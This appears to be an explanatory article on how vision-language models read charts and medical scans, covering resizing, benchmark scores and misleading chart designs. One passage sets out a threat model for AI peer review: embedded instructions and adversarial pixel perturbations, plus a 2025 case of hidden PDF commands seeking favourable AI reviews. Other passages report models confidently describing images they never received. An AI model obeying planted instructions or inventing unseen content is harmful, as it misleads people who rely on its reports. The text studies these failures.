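# The integrity of charts, plots and scans as evidence for AI systems

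## How does an AI system read a figure, and how can the figure mislead it?

A vision-language model, such as Claude, Gemini or a GPT model, takes images and text as input and answers in text. People give these models charts, plots and medical scans as well as ordinary photographs. Such figures serve as evidence because people rely partly on them when deciding whether to accept a paper, treat a patient or change a budget. The evidence is sound only if the figure accurately represents the data or the body behind it and the model reads the figure correctly. Either condition can fail, by accident or because someone deliberately causes it to.

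The best-documented use is in peer review, where experts judge a paper before publication. AAAI, a large AI conference, gave an AI-written review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system resampled the images in each paper to 250 dots per inch, converted the PDF to text, and worked through both versions in several stages for less than a dollar a paper. The AI reviews included no scores and did not replace any human reviewers. Of the reviewers and chairs who answered a survey, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 230 publications and institutional records in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* and found AI used both in official reviewing of this kind and as an aid to individual reviewers.

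AI is widely used to read medical images, but that use is hard to count. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of people who ask AI systems about health at more than 230 million a day, but does not separate questions with a picture from questions without one. Anthropic and OpenAI both tell developers not to rely on their general models for CT scans. The evidence of use in finance is thinner still. *Chartographer* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) lists financial reports and dashboards among the documents that people increasingly have these models summarise, but it describes a general trend and names no specific deployment.

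### From image file to answer

Suppose a researcher has a chart with two bars, showing that 50% of patients recovered on an old drug and 54% on a new one. The vertical axis runs from 0 to 60, with a number at every ten and a tick 2 pixels thick at every percentage point. The axis is 2,400 pixels tall in an image of 4,000 × 3,000 pixels. The researcher uploads the image and asks how much higher the recovery rate was on the new drug.

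The service first shrinks any image that exceeds its limits. Anthropic's *Vision*, the developer guide for Claude, gives the main limit as a number of visual tokens, the units in which the model takes in an image. One token covers a block of 28 × 28 pixels, so an image of width w and height h uses ⌈w/28⌉ × ⌈h/28⌉ tokens, where the brackets mean rounding up. The bar chart would need 143 × 108 = 15,444 tokens. Claude 4.7 and later models accept at most 4,784 and older ones 1,568, so the service shrinks the chart to fit. Even fairly small images can exceed the older limit. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of an A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch, which the service shrinks from 1075 × 1520 pixels to 924 × 1307.

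Other companies use different rules. OpenAI counts blocks of 32 × 32 pixels, and its default for GPT-6 Astra keeps large images at full size but rejects any above 30,000 blocks. Google allots about 1,120 tokens to an image by default. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, checked such rules against the token counts the services reported and calculated the size at which a 4000 × 3000 pixel image reaches the model. The last two columns below use their sizes to scale a 2-pixel tick mark and a lesion 20 pixels across in a scan of the same dimensions.

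| Service and setting | Image the model receives | 2-pixel tick | 20-pixel lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2212 × 1659 | 1.1 px | 11 px |
| Older Claude models | 1270 × 952 | 0.6 px | 6 px |
| Gemini, default | long side about 2,300 (estimate) | 1.2 px | 12 px |
| OpenAI, default | 4000 × 3000 | 2 px | 20 px |
| OpenAI, "high" setting | 1824 × 1368 | 0.9 px | 9 px |

A pixel grid cannot show a line 0.6 pixels thick. If the resizing averages neighbouring pixels, a black tick turns into a grey one about 60% as dark, or spreads over two rows and becomes even fainter.

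For Claude, at least, this shrinking accounts for much of what the model fails to read. Vohra and Xu printed random five-character codes on plain backgrounds and measured the smallest text each model could read half the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed letters 4 pixels tall on a small image and 12 pixels tall on an 8000 × 6000 image. They then repeated the test with the older, tighter limit, which keeps 1.74 times fewer pixels along each side. If shrinking were the whole explanation, the letters would have to be 1.74 times taller. The measured ratios for the two Claude models were 1.73 and 1.78 on the largest image, and about 1.55 on a smaller one. Vohra and Xu tested no medical images, and the models would probably do worse on a lesion than on black print, because a lesion has soft edges and little contrast.

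After the image is resized, a neural network called an encoder turns each block of pixels, or patch, into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the patch contains. LLaVA-1.5, an early open model, resizes every image to 336 × 336 pixels and produces a grid of 24 × 24 vectors, or 576 tokens, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). Newer models often merge neighbouring patches. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL combines four 16-pixel patches into one 32-pixel token. Because the grid is usually fixed, the number of tokens depends on the image's area and not its content, as *RVLM* (Khosla, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out. The white margin of the bar chart therefore gets as many tokens per square inch as the bars.

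This affects how precisely a model can read a value off an axis. After shrinking, one percentage point covers 22 pixels on a current Claude model and 13 on an older one, so a single 28-pixel token spans 1.3 points on the current model and 2.2 on the older. To answer 54 rather than 53 or 55, the model has to recover a position inside a token from that token's list of numbers. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026) measures the problem with S, the side of the target in the received image divided by the side of a token. The lesion in the table has an S of about 0.4 on a current Claude model. Details that survive resizing can also fade during encoding. *ResVision* (2026) reports that a narrow gap or a small symbol may be present in the image and still weaken when the encoder compresses it together with the texture around it.

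Finally, a small connecting network converts the vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the image, the question and any caption or surrounding document as one sequence, and writes its answer one token at a time, each a likely continuation of everything before it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI passes the image file's metadata to the model, so the model never receives a date, a camera model or a signed record of origin stored in the file.

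### Answers that do not come from the picture

The model can complete this last step without using the image. The language model has learned from a vast amount of text which answers usually go with which questions, and *CounterCount* (2026) attributes cases where prior knowledge overrides visible evidence to this training. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced such cases by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo and a fifth leg to a dog, then asking five leading models of the time to count the stripes or legs. The models had answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17%, and about three-quarters of their answers gave the familiar number.

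Unlike a picture of a five-legged dog, though, an ordinary bar chart isn't designed to prompt an answer from memory. In a more relevant test, Jiang and colleagues redrew published charts with new data, kept the questions the same, and looked at cases where a model had answered correctly on the original. Depending on the collection, commercial models repeated their old answer, now wrong, on 0.5% to 9.4% of the redrawn charts, and gave a different wrong answer on 6.6% to 32.7%. So memory is a source of error with charts, but apparently a minor one compared with misreading. Jiang and colleagues also note that a repeated answer need not come from memory.

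When Asadi and colleagues asked frontier models about images that had not been supplied, the models confidently described them more than 60% of the time on average. On standard tests of image understanding, four models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. This is partly because the wording of the tests gives answers away. A small text-only model that the researchers trained on the questions from a chest X-ray test beat radiologists on that test. Still, if an upload fails, a user may get a fluent report on a scan that the model never received.

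Captions also influence how a model reads a figure. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026), Oamen, Osei and colleagues rewrote the captions of scientific figures to include two or three plausible false claims, then measured how often each model's description followed the image instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 followed the image for 89% of the claims, compared with 5% for Phi-4 Multimodal, a small open model. Oamen and colleagues suspect that models follow false captions because they are trained to follow the text a user provides. Earlier work reviewed in *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) found that model size, the relevance of the text and whether it comes before the image also affect how much models follow the text.

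Ideally, a model would indicate when it cannot make out a detail, but models do this unevenly. When Oamen and colleagues blurred a label beyond recovery and asked about it, Gemini 3.1 Pro acknowledged the problem 71% of the time and GPT-5.2 only 8%. Vohra and Xu, however, found Gemini models overconfident. Where the full photo had apparently lost a detail that enlarged sections of it preserved, two smaller Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer in 43% and 48% of cases, against 5% and 9% for two Claude models. The two studies tested different models and asked different kinds of questions, and Vohra and Xu used multiple choice, which always offers a plausible guess. How often a model acknowledges such problems in one question format is therefore poor evidence of how often it will in another.

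### Four failures, one bar chart

The chart of the two drugs can lead a model to a wrong conclusion in four different ways.

1. **Misreading.** The chart is honest and the model gets it wrong. It takes the taller bar for 60 and reports a gain of ten points, or it repeats a caption that says recovery doubled.
2. **Deceptive design.** The numbers are true, but the axis starts at 48. The bars now stand 2 and 6 units tall, so the new drug looks three times as good as the old one, when the true ratio is 1.08. A design feature with this effect is a misleader.
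3. **Alteration aimed at the model.** The bars and the axis are honest, but somebody has changed the image so that the model reports a large benefit. The change may be an adversarial perturbation, a computed shift in pixel values that a person hardly notices, or an embedded instruction, text that the model reads as a command.
4. **Forgery.** The axis starts at zero and the file contains no tricks, but only 50% of patients recovered on the new drug, or the trial never took place. The model reads 54% correctly and is wrong about the world.

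These failures can overlap. A forger can also truncate the axis, and a false caption under an accurate chart may be a mistake or a deliberate deception. Separating the failures is still useful because better vision would prevent most misreading but would not make a forged bar less convincing.

### Who can change what

Zhao, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?*, set out the limits of an attacker in peer review, and their scheme carries over to other settings. An AI reviewer M takes a prompt P, the text of the paper T and its images I, and returns a review R and scores S:

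(R, S) = M(P, T, I)

A dishonest author controls T and I but cannot change P or M. The author tries to raise the overall score as far as possible above the clean paper's score. Whoever maintains the charts on a business dashboard is in the same position, as is whoever can edit a scan before the model receives it, who may not be the person who made it.

A model can misread a figure even when the person who made it is honest, and that person may not know that a model will read it. A human reader would usually do better, since a person can look closely at the tick marks, but models have trouble with things that people find easy. OpenAI lists rotated text and graphs that mix solid, dashed and dotted lines among its models' known weaknesses.

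The person who draws the chart controls the misleader and needs no knowledge of AI to create one. It may also be unintentional, since a charting program can cut off an axis by default. A misleader can fool a hurried human viewer as well as the model, but anyone who reads the axis numbers can correct for it.

Alteration is the failure where the attacker's knowledge of the model matters. In what Zhao and colleagues call a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internal parameters and adds content containing instructions. They consider this the easiest threat to carry out against a deployed reviewer. There is a precedent in text. *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how, in mid-2025, readers discovered papers with invisible commands hidden in the PDF to obtain favourable AI reviews. A white-box attack uses the model's internal parameters to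 compute the perturbation. Outside authors rarely have these for a commercial system, so Zhao and colleagues treat the white-box case as an upper bound on the danger. They also treat it as a way to compute an altered image on an open model and then try it on a closed one, which is called transfer if it works. A person viewing the bar chart would see the same two bars before and after the perturbation, draw the right conclusion and have little reason to suspect the file, but could notice a visible instruction if they looked.

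A forger controls everything in the figure and doesn't need to know anything about the model. Human viewers are as vulnerable as the AI, because the picture alone may contain no error. The model may also fail to recognise a synthetic picture. Anthropic states that Claude cannot determine whether an image is AI-generated, and warns developers not to use it for that purpose. A reader has to check the trial records to learn whether 54% of the patients really recovered.

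## How well do AI models read honest charts?

Researchers measure misreading mainly through chart question answering, a test in which a model answers questions about the data in a chart image and testers compare its answers with reference answers. For the chart of the two drugs, a simple question would be "What percentage of patients recovered on the new drug?", with 54 as the reference answer. Harder questions involve comparing bars, adding up segments or finding the year in which a line peaked. A model's score is the share of questions it answers correctly, so it depends heavily on what the testers accept as correct.

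### The 5% rule

Nobody can read an exact number off a bar that ends between two tick marks. ChartQA, a widely used test from 2022, therefore accepts any number within 5% of the reference answer, though words have to match exactly. Moured, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CHAOS*, describe this rule, called relaxed accuracy, as the standard way to score numerical answers. If the reference answer is y and the model answers ŷ, the answer passes when

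|ŷ − y| ≤ 0.05 × |y|

A 5% tolerance accepts any reading from 47.5 to 52.5 for the old drug, where 50% of patients recovered, and from 51.3 to 56.7 for the new drug, where 54% did. Because these ranges overlap, a model that reads both bars as 52 gets full marks on both items, and anyone relying on it would conclude that the new drug makes no difference. A model that reads the old drug as 52.5 and the new one as 51.5 also gets full marks, even though its readings make the new drug look worse. If the question asked for the difference directly, only answers between 3.8 and 4.2 points would pass, and both models would fail. Applied literally to years, the same rule would accept 1919 for 2020.

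Some newer tests handle this better. Jiang and colleagues, whose redrawn charts were described in the previous section, used a language model as the judge. They told it to require exact years and names but to accept values too close to the correct one to tell apart on the axis. Three judge models agreed with one another on about 98% of decisions. The data company Surge AI has the experts who write the questions for its Chartography test set an accepted range for each one. On a growth chart for four-year-old girls, the reference height is 100.5 cm and the accepted range is 100 to 101 cm. The 5% rule would have accepted roughly 95.5 to 105.5 cm, a range ten times as wide.

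### From PlotQA to CharXiv

The early tests were large and simple. PlotQA (2020) has 28.9 million questions about 224,377 plots, but *Losing the Plot* (Shin, Sampson and colleagues, 2025) points out that the questions come from templates and so vary little in the reasoning they require. ChartQA added charts from the web and questions written by people. Most of its charts are bar, line and pie charts with the numbers printed on them, so a model can often find the answer as text without judging a length or a position.

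Later tests used harder material. CharXiv (2024) uses 2,323 charts from scientific preprints and asks about both basic elements, such as labels, and relationships that take several steps to work out. ChartQAPro (2025) has 1,341 charts from 157 sources and includes hypothetical questions and fact-checking. ChartMuseum (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) has 1,162 questions that experts wrote to test both visual and textual reasoning. The paper also describes a test on synthetic charts that a model could solve only by looking. As the charts became visually more complex, the models' accuracy fell sharply, but people's did not.

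RealChart2Code measures a different skill, recreating a chart as code. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models lose about half their performance* reports that 14 models were tested on complex, multi-part charts of real data, and that the best commercial ones lost nearly half their performance compared with simpler tests.

Models have caught up fast on the question-answering tests, though. Surge AI says that models of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's generation had largely solved ChartQA and that several models now exceed 80% on ChartMuseum. It adds that many of the remaining errors seem to be mistakes in the reference answers. Surge AI has an interest in saying this because it offers a harder test, but Mercor, which also runs AI benchmarks, lists a top score of 95.3% on CharXiv.

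Mercor has also extended CharXiv with a held-out version, and there the same models do much worse:

| Model | Public CharXiv | Held-out version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 82.7% |
| Qwen 3.8-Max | 94.1% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.1% | 82.9% |

The models may have seen the public questions in training, or the new questions may be harder; we can't tell which from these figures. Either way, the gap between the best and worst of these four models shrinks from 2.5 points on the public version to 0.2 on the new one, so a small lead on the public version is a weak reason to prefer one model.

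A model's score also depends on how it was tested, and means little without those details. Claude Fable 5 scored 88.9% on CharXiv's reasoning questions without tools and 93.5% with them, according to jc-aiwiki, a wiki that collects results from AI companies' documents and took these figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026). The older Claude Opus 4.8 gained more from tools, rising from 80.5% to 89.9%. GPT-5.4 scored 93.4% in Mercor's ranking, at a very high reasoning setting, but only 77.0% when Jiang and colleagues ran it at default settings on a sample of 148 CharXiv questions. Some of that difference may come from which questions they sampled.

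### A test designed for people

*LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (Seto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people by adapting a test that psychologists and designers use to measure how well people understand charts. The test has 53 multiple-choice and true-or-false questions on 12 kinds of chart. The researchers drew new charts and wrote new questions so that models could not answer from memory. They asked each model each question 120 times, in separate sessions and with the answer options in different orders. Gemini 3 Flash answered 93.7% correctly, GPT-5.2 Pro 91.1% and Claude Opus 4.5 79.9%.

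The human results come from the original study of the test, so the public saw the original charts and the models saw the new ones. With that reservation, the models did very well. Gemini and GPT-5.2 each either scored perfectly or beat the public by more than five percentage points on 47 of the 53 questions, and Claude did so on 40. They were especially good with stacked charts, which people find hard because most segments don't start at the baseline. But they failed badly on a few questions that most people got right. Each row below is a single question:

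| Chart and task | Public | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked area chart: read a value | 15% | 45% | 100% | 100% |
| Stacked bar chart: read a share | 36% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Scatterplot: read a value | 85% | 0% | 33% | 7% |
| Stacked area chart: find an extreme | 97% | 0% | 0% | 35% |
| Shaded map: compare regions | 92% | 96% | 1% | 100% |

Some of these scores are far below chance. The scatterplot question had four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time, but Gemini was right only 7% of the time. On the map question, which had two options, GPT-5.2 was wrong 99% of the time. It was evidently repeating the same mistake, so taking the majority of several answers would not have helped. Each row is one question, so the scatterplot result could reflect one awkward chart rather than a general weakness. All three models read a value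 off a line chart perfectly.

Claude's zeros are harder to interpret. Seto and colleagues asked for only a letter, but Claude tended to explain each option, and the script that extracted its answers marked it wrong even when it had chosen correctly. When the researchers added one worked example to the prompt, Claude's score fell to 57.3%, while the other two models improved slightly. Its 79.9% therefore partly reflects how well it followed the required format. In a separate experiment on naming the misleading features of a chart, Claude did best of the three, though none did well.

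### The same question with new data

Jiang and colleagues tested whether AI models get right answers on published tests by reading the charts. They took 440 questions from ChartQA, CharXiv and ChartMuseum and had GPT-5.2 convert each chart into data and the code to draw it. The model compared its redrawn chart with the original and revised it up to five times, and human reviewers took over the difficult cases. A program then generated ten new sets of data for each chart, and a second program computed the correct answer for each set. A model that reads the charts should do about as well on the new versions as on the originals.

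On ChartQA, commercial models scored almost as well on the new versions as on the originals, averaging 88.6% compared with 91.6%. Their average rose slightly on CharXiv, from 59.2% to 61.6%, but fell on ChartMuseum, from 56.7% to 44.7%. GPT-5.4, one of the strongest models in the study, dropped from 70.4% to 55.4% on ChartMuseum.

These averages mix questions that a model had answered correctly with questions it had got wrong, so gains on one group can hide losses on the other. Jiang and colleagues therefore also looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly on the original chart. By that measure the losses are large. But the researchers had also redrawn every chart with its data unchanged, and their results allow a comparison of the two, pooled here over all 15 models:

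| Source of the chart | Still correct after redrawing, same data | Still correct with new data |
|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 95% | 90% |
| CharXiv | 83% | 67% |
| ChartMuseum | 78% | 55% |

On all three tests, about half the loss appears before anyone has changed a number. The redrawn ChartMuseum charts weren't harder overall, since the models gained almost exactly as many correct answers as they lost. A different font, a sharper image or just a second attempt seems able to change many of their answers on difficult charts from right to wrong or the reverse. Jiang and colleagues ran five GPT models on ChartMuseum two more times. On about two-thirds of the questions that a model had first answered correctly and then failed, it failed in both extra runs.

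The other half of the loss comes with the new data. Memory is apparently a minor cause, as the previous section noted, but it may explain one error. On a chart of the ages at which people take up and give up various activities, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly named watching television as the longest-lasting time-waster. It gave the same answer on a new version of the chart, where it was wrong, and its explanation fitted the old chart better than the new one. Some new charts were also harder. On one, a line now peaked at a month with no label on the axis, and most of the models shown picked a nearby month that had one.

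The models handled new data best when the chart printed the relevant information as text, and worst when they had to judge marks such as lines and areas. For example, on a chart that printed each party's number of seats, every model shown correctly changed its answer from 47 to 72.

### Blurred, noisy and partly hidden charts

Most tests use clean images, but a chart in a scanned report or a phone photo may be blurred, faded or partly covered. Moured and colleagues applied ten kinds of such damage to ChartQA charts at three levels of severity, which they set with the help of 42 volunteers. At the easy level, at least 90% of the volunteers could still read the chart. The middle level was where the most volunteers first succeeded, and the hard level was the most severe at which anyone could answer correctly.

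| Model | Clean | Easy | Middle | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 87.8% | 85.5% | 75.2% | 49.9% |
| InternVL2 | 85.1% | 81.0% | 67.8% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4o | 72.5% | 69.9% | 62.4% | 45.5% |
| ChartInstruct | 66.6% | 38.4% | 27.4% | 16.6% |

The general models lost only a few points on charts that people read without trouble. They lost many more at the hard level, but most people couldn't read those charts either, so this doesn't show that the models are worse than people. ChartInstruct, a model trained specifically on charts, lost far more than the general models, even at the easy level. These models all date from 2024 or 2025, and the results may not hold for current ones.

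Whether a model flags a damaged chart it can't read is arguably more important than its accuracy. Shin and colleagues tested this with CHART NOISe, a set of questions modelled on a Korean university entrance exam, in which the model must find the one false statement about a chart. On 100 clean charts, GPT-4o got 70 right, Claude Sonnet 4 got 76 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 88. Under heavy motion blur, Claude got 45 right and questioned the image or asked for clarification in 25 cases, while GPT-4o got 49 right and did so in 6. Under heavy random noise, Gemini fell to 67 and GPT-4o to 59, and none of the three models questioned the image or asked for clarification.

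Covering part of the chart had a similar effect. Shin and colleagues hid at most 7% of the image, covering important text such as axis labels and legends. Gemini's score dropped from 88 to 76, but only to 87 when they covered a random block of similar size. The models often answered from what remained without mentioning that anything was missing. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, such an answer does no worse than a request for a better image, though the request is far more useful to someone relying on the chart. Newer models also differ widely in how often they say they can't read a blurred label, as the previous section described.

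### Charts that professionals use

The charts that doctors, engineers and traders work from are often harder to read than those in the older tests. Surge AI's Chartography covers survival curves, wind maps, candlestick charts of share prices and other specialised formats, with questions written by people who use them at work. When Surge AI introduced it, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 45%. By late November 2026, Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page, which ranks models on all its tests, listed Gemini 4 Argon first at 71.6%, with GPT-6 Astra at 71.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.3%.

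The errors Surge AI describes come from the earlier round of models. On a diagram of material flows, every model found the largest flow into a sector but missed three thinner ones beside it. In other cases, models followed the right curve but misread its height by two gridlines. One question involved the stone apron that protects the ground below a drainage pipe, with a flow smaller than any on the chart. Engineers use the lowest plotted value in that situation, but most models extended the curve beyond the chart. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help, because a model that misread a value at the start tended to keep it and calculate correctly from it.

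Questions about charts often require several readings, so small error rates add up. If a model read each value correctly 93% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all five values in a calculation right only about 70% of the time. A score above 90% on ChartQA or CharXiv is therefore good evidence that a model can answer short questions about clean charts of familiar kinds, but weak evidence that it can compare two survival curves in a submitted paper. A test of that ability would have to use survival curves and accept only errors smaller than the difference between the treatments.

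## Can a chart with true data mislead a model?

A chart can contain only true numbers and still lead a model to a false conclusion. One example is the version of the drug chart whose axis started at 48. Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations*, report that researchers have documented more than 70 kinds of misleader in real charts. The table applies seven common ones to the two drugs' recovery rates, 50% and 54%.

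| Misleader | What it does to the drug chart | Is the true answer still in the chart? |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated axis | The axis starts at 48, so the bars stand 2 and 6 units tall | Yes, in the numbers on the axis |
| Inverted axis | The axis numbers run from top to bottom, so a line that climbs from 50% to 54% slopes downward | Yes, in the order of the numbers |
| Dual axis | The old drug has an axis from 0 to 100 and the new one an axis from 0 to 60, so the bars fill 50% and 90% of the height | Yes, if the chart shows which axis belongs to which bar |
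| Uneven ticks | Equal gaps separate 0, 50, 52 and 54, so the bars stand one and three steps tall | Yes, if every tick has a number |
| Area encoding | Two circles replace the bars, with the radius in proportion to the value, so an 8% difference becomes 17% in area | Only if the chart prints the values or explains the scale |
| 3D effect | Perspective makes the nearer bar look larger | Yes if the chart prints the values, otherwise only roughly |
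| Cherry-picking | The trial ran in ten hospitals and the chart shows the three with the best results | No |

A chart that shows values as circle areas can mislead even when the circles are drawn correctly. People tend to underestimate differences in area, so a circle with twice the area looks less than twice as big.

### The lie factor

Edward Tufte, a statistician who wrote influential books on chart design, proposed a measure of such distortion in 1983. His lie factor compares the change that a graphic shows with the change in the data:

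lie factor = (relative change in the graphic) / (relative change in the data)

Tonglet and colleagues reproduce a chart of home sales, which rose from 15,509 in 2015 to 16,303 in 2016, an increase of 794 / 15,509 = 5.1%. The chart's axis starts at 15,000, so the bars are 509 and 1,303 units tall, and the second is 794 / 509 = 156% taller than the first. The lie factor, the ratio of the second percentage to the first, is about 30. An undistorted bar chart has a factor of 1, and Tufte regarded anything above 1.05 or below 0.95 as a substantial distortion.

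For two bars, the formula simplifies. If the first value is y and the axis starts at b, the lie factor is

y / (y − b)

The second value cancels out, so the distortion depends only on the first value and the baseline. For the drug chart, the distortion factor is 50 / (50 − 48) = 25. Circles whose radii are proportional to the values distort much less. If one value is r times the other, the factor is r + 1, or 3 when the value doubles.

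The lie factor doesn't capture every way a chart can mislead. A chart that shows only the three best hospitals can have a perfect lie factor of 1, because it draws the selected numbers to scale.

### When an axis can start above zero

A bar represents a value by its length, so if the bottom is cut off, the bars' lengths are no longer proportional to their values. A line chart represents values by position, and its readers usually want to see how those values change. If a patient's temperature rose from 37 °C to 39.5 °C, for example, the line would look almost flat on an axis that starts at zero, which would hide the fever.

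The lie factor is a poor guide here, because zero on the Celsius scale is arbitrary. The patient's temperature rises by 6.8% in Celsius and by 4.6% in Fahrenheit, so the same drawing would have two different lie factors. A truncated axis is reasonable when small changes matter, the marks don't represent values by length, and the axis is clearly numbered. The drug results could fairly appear as two dots on an axis from 48 to 56.

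An axis range can also be too wide. Tonglet and colleagues count this as a misleader because it makes real changes look trivial. Whether a range is too wide or too narrow depends on what size of change matters to the reader, which the chart often doesn't show.

### Models from 2023 and 2024

Tonglet and colleagues tested 19 models released in 2023 and 2024 on 143 charts covering 17 kinds of misleading design. On average, the models answered 26.4% of questions about these charts correctly, compared with 25.6% for random guessing. They averaged about 50% on 124 honest charts. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 39.9% on the misleading charts and 71.8% on the honest ones.

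Many of these charts came from CALVI and CHARTOM, two tests that researchers had designed for people, so human results are available for comparison:

| Test | People, honest charts | People, misleading charts | Models, honest charts | Models, misleading charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALVI | 80% | 39% | 52% | 24% |
| CHARTOM | 89% | 49% | 48% | 22% |

Both groups lost about half their accuracy. The models did worse than people on the misleading charts, but they also did worse on the honest ones. The CHARTOM comparison is more reliable than the CALVI one because each question appears twice, once with an honest chart and once with a misleading chart of the same data. CALVI's honest and misleading charts come with different questions, which may differ in difficulty.

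Models and people were not always misled by the same designs. On charts with area encoding, people answered 91.5% of questions correctly and models only 7.4%. Models did better than people on charts with dual axes, answering 35.5% correctly compared with 16.1%. Both groups had trouble with 3D effects. The model figures come from only five charts with area encoding and eight with dual axes, so they show that the weaknesses differ but don't measure them precisely.

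The models did comparatively well, at 44.4%, on charts whose bars or circles contradicted the printed numbers. This fits how models perform on charts that aren't misleading, where they read printed text better than lengths and positions.

Models also scored higher on real misleading charts (34.7%) than on invented ones (24% on CALVI and 22% on CHARTOM). Some of that advantage probably came from memory. Tonglet and colleagues identified 22 questions about real charts that could be answered from general knowledge. GPT-4o got 77% of them right with the chart and 50% without it. General knowledge would not help a model read a chart of a new drug trial or last week's sales.

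A second experiment tested whether models judged the same data consistently. It used four pairs of charts from an earlier study of human readers, each with an honest and a misleading version. The models rated, for example, how much home sales had increased, from 1 for "a little" to 6 for "a lot". Truncating the axis significantly changed the ratings for both a bar chart and a line chart. Distorting the sizes in a bubble chart or showing a pie chart in 3D had no significant effect. The average shifts were similar to those in people, but four pairs is a very small sample, and these ratings have no correct answer.

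Newer models do better on misleading charts, but they have also improved on honest ones. Tonglet and colleagues ran three commercial models from 2025 on the same questions. The best was right 55.9% of the time on the misleading charts and 89.5% on the honest ones, a gap of 34 points, compared with 32 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Do the errors follow the deception?

A model that scores no better than chance may be confused by the chart, or it may be drawing exactly the conclusion that the design suggests. The second possibility is worse, because whoever draws the chart can then choose the error. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Mirage*, call the suggested conclusion the trap answer and define it by two inferences:

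trap answer = inference(visual trend) ≠ inference(data) = correct answer

If a line slopes downward only because its axis is inverted, the value rose, and a model misled by the chart would say it fell.

*Unmasking Deceptive Visuals* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) introduced Misleading ChartQA, a test in which these answers can be counted separately. Experts wrote a sample question for each of 60 combinations of misleader and chart type. GPT-4o then produced variations with new data and styling, and 20 doctoral students in data visualisation checked them. The finished set has 3,026 multiple-choice questions, each with one option marked as the trap.

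Sixteen models answered a sample of 605 questions. The best, the open model InternVL2.5-78B, got 48% right. GPT-4o chose the correct answer 35% of the time and the trap 38% of the time, so the trap accounted for 59% of its errors. Guessing would produce 34%. The trap accounted for 37% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's errors, which is close to the guessing rate.

The kind of misleader made a large difference. These are the results for all the models together:

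| Misleader | Correct answer | Trap answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted axis or scale | 24% | 67% | 9% |
| Cherry-picking | 32% | 52% | 16% |
| Dual axes | 33% | 36% | 31% |
| Unsuitable axis range, including truncation | 29% | 33% | 38% |
| Marks out of proportion to the data | 41% | 19% | 41% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | 49% |

When an axis was inverted, almost nine in ten of the models' errors were the trap answer, the wrong answer that the distortion suggests. The models evidently took the direction of the line to be the direction of the data. Marks drawn out of proportion also caused many errors, but these matched the trap answer no more often than guesses would. Someone trying to deceive a model could therefore predict its mistake much better with an inverted axis than with a distorted bar.

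Misleading charts remain a problem for newer models. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B, a later open model, correctly answered 45.6% of questions about such charts.

Misleading ChartQA includes no fair versions of its charts for comparison. Some of the questions may simply be hard, so a model that fails one might have failed it on a fair chart too.

### The same data drawn twice

For *The Perils of Chart Deception* (2025), Mahbub, Islam and colleagues charted each of 800 real datasets twice, once honestly and once with one of eight misleading designs. Ten models judged both versions on a seven-point scale, with no hint of deception in the prompt. The researchers then tested whether each design systematically shifted a model's answers in one direction.

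Inverted axes shifted the answers of all ten models. Stretching or squeezing a line chart shifted nine, and truncating the axis of a bar chart shifted seven, but 3D pie charts affected only three. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most resistant models, with significant shifts on three of the eight designs. Its answers mentioned the inversion for 79 of the 100 charts with an inverted axis, while those of the five open models never did.

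A shift in the answers doesn't show which answer was right, and a misleading chart might even push a mistaken model towards the truth. In a larger study, Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*, therefore computed the correct answer to every question from the data. They measured how much further from it each model landed on the misleading version. For N pairs of charts, the Deception Score is

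(1/N) × Σ ( |M − G| − |O − G| )

where G is the correct answer on the seven-point scale, O is the model's answer on the honest chart and M its answer on the misleading one. If the correct answer is 3 and a model answers 4 on the honest chart and 6 on the misleading one, that pair contributes 3 − 1 = 2. A score of zero means that the misleading charts added no error on average.

The study covered four sizes of one open model, Qwen3-VL, where 2B stands for two billion parameters:

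| Model | All eight designs | Inverted axis | Truncated axis | Wrong type of chart for the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 0.25 | 2.57 | 0.00 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 0.56 | 2.61 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.64 | 2.09 | 0.66 | 1.58 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.62 | 2.11 | 0.15 | 1.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 1.97 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.42 | 2.19 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
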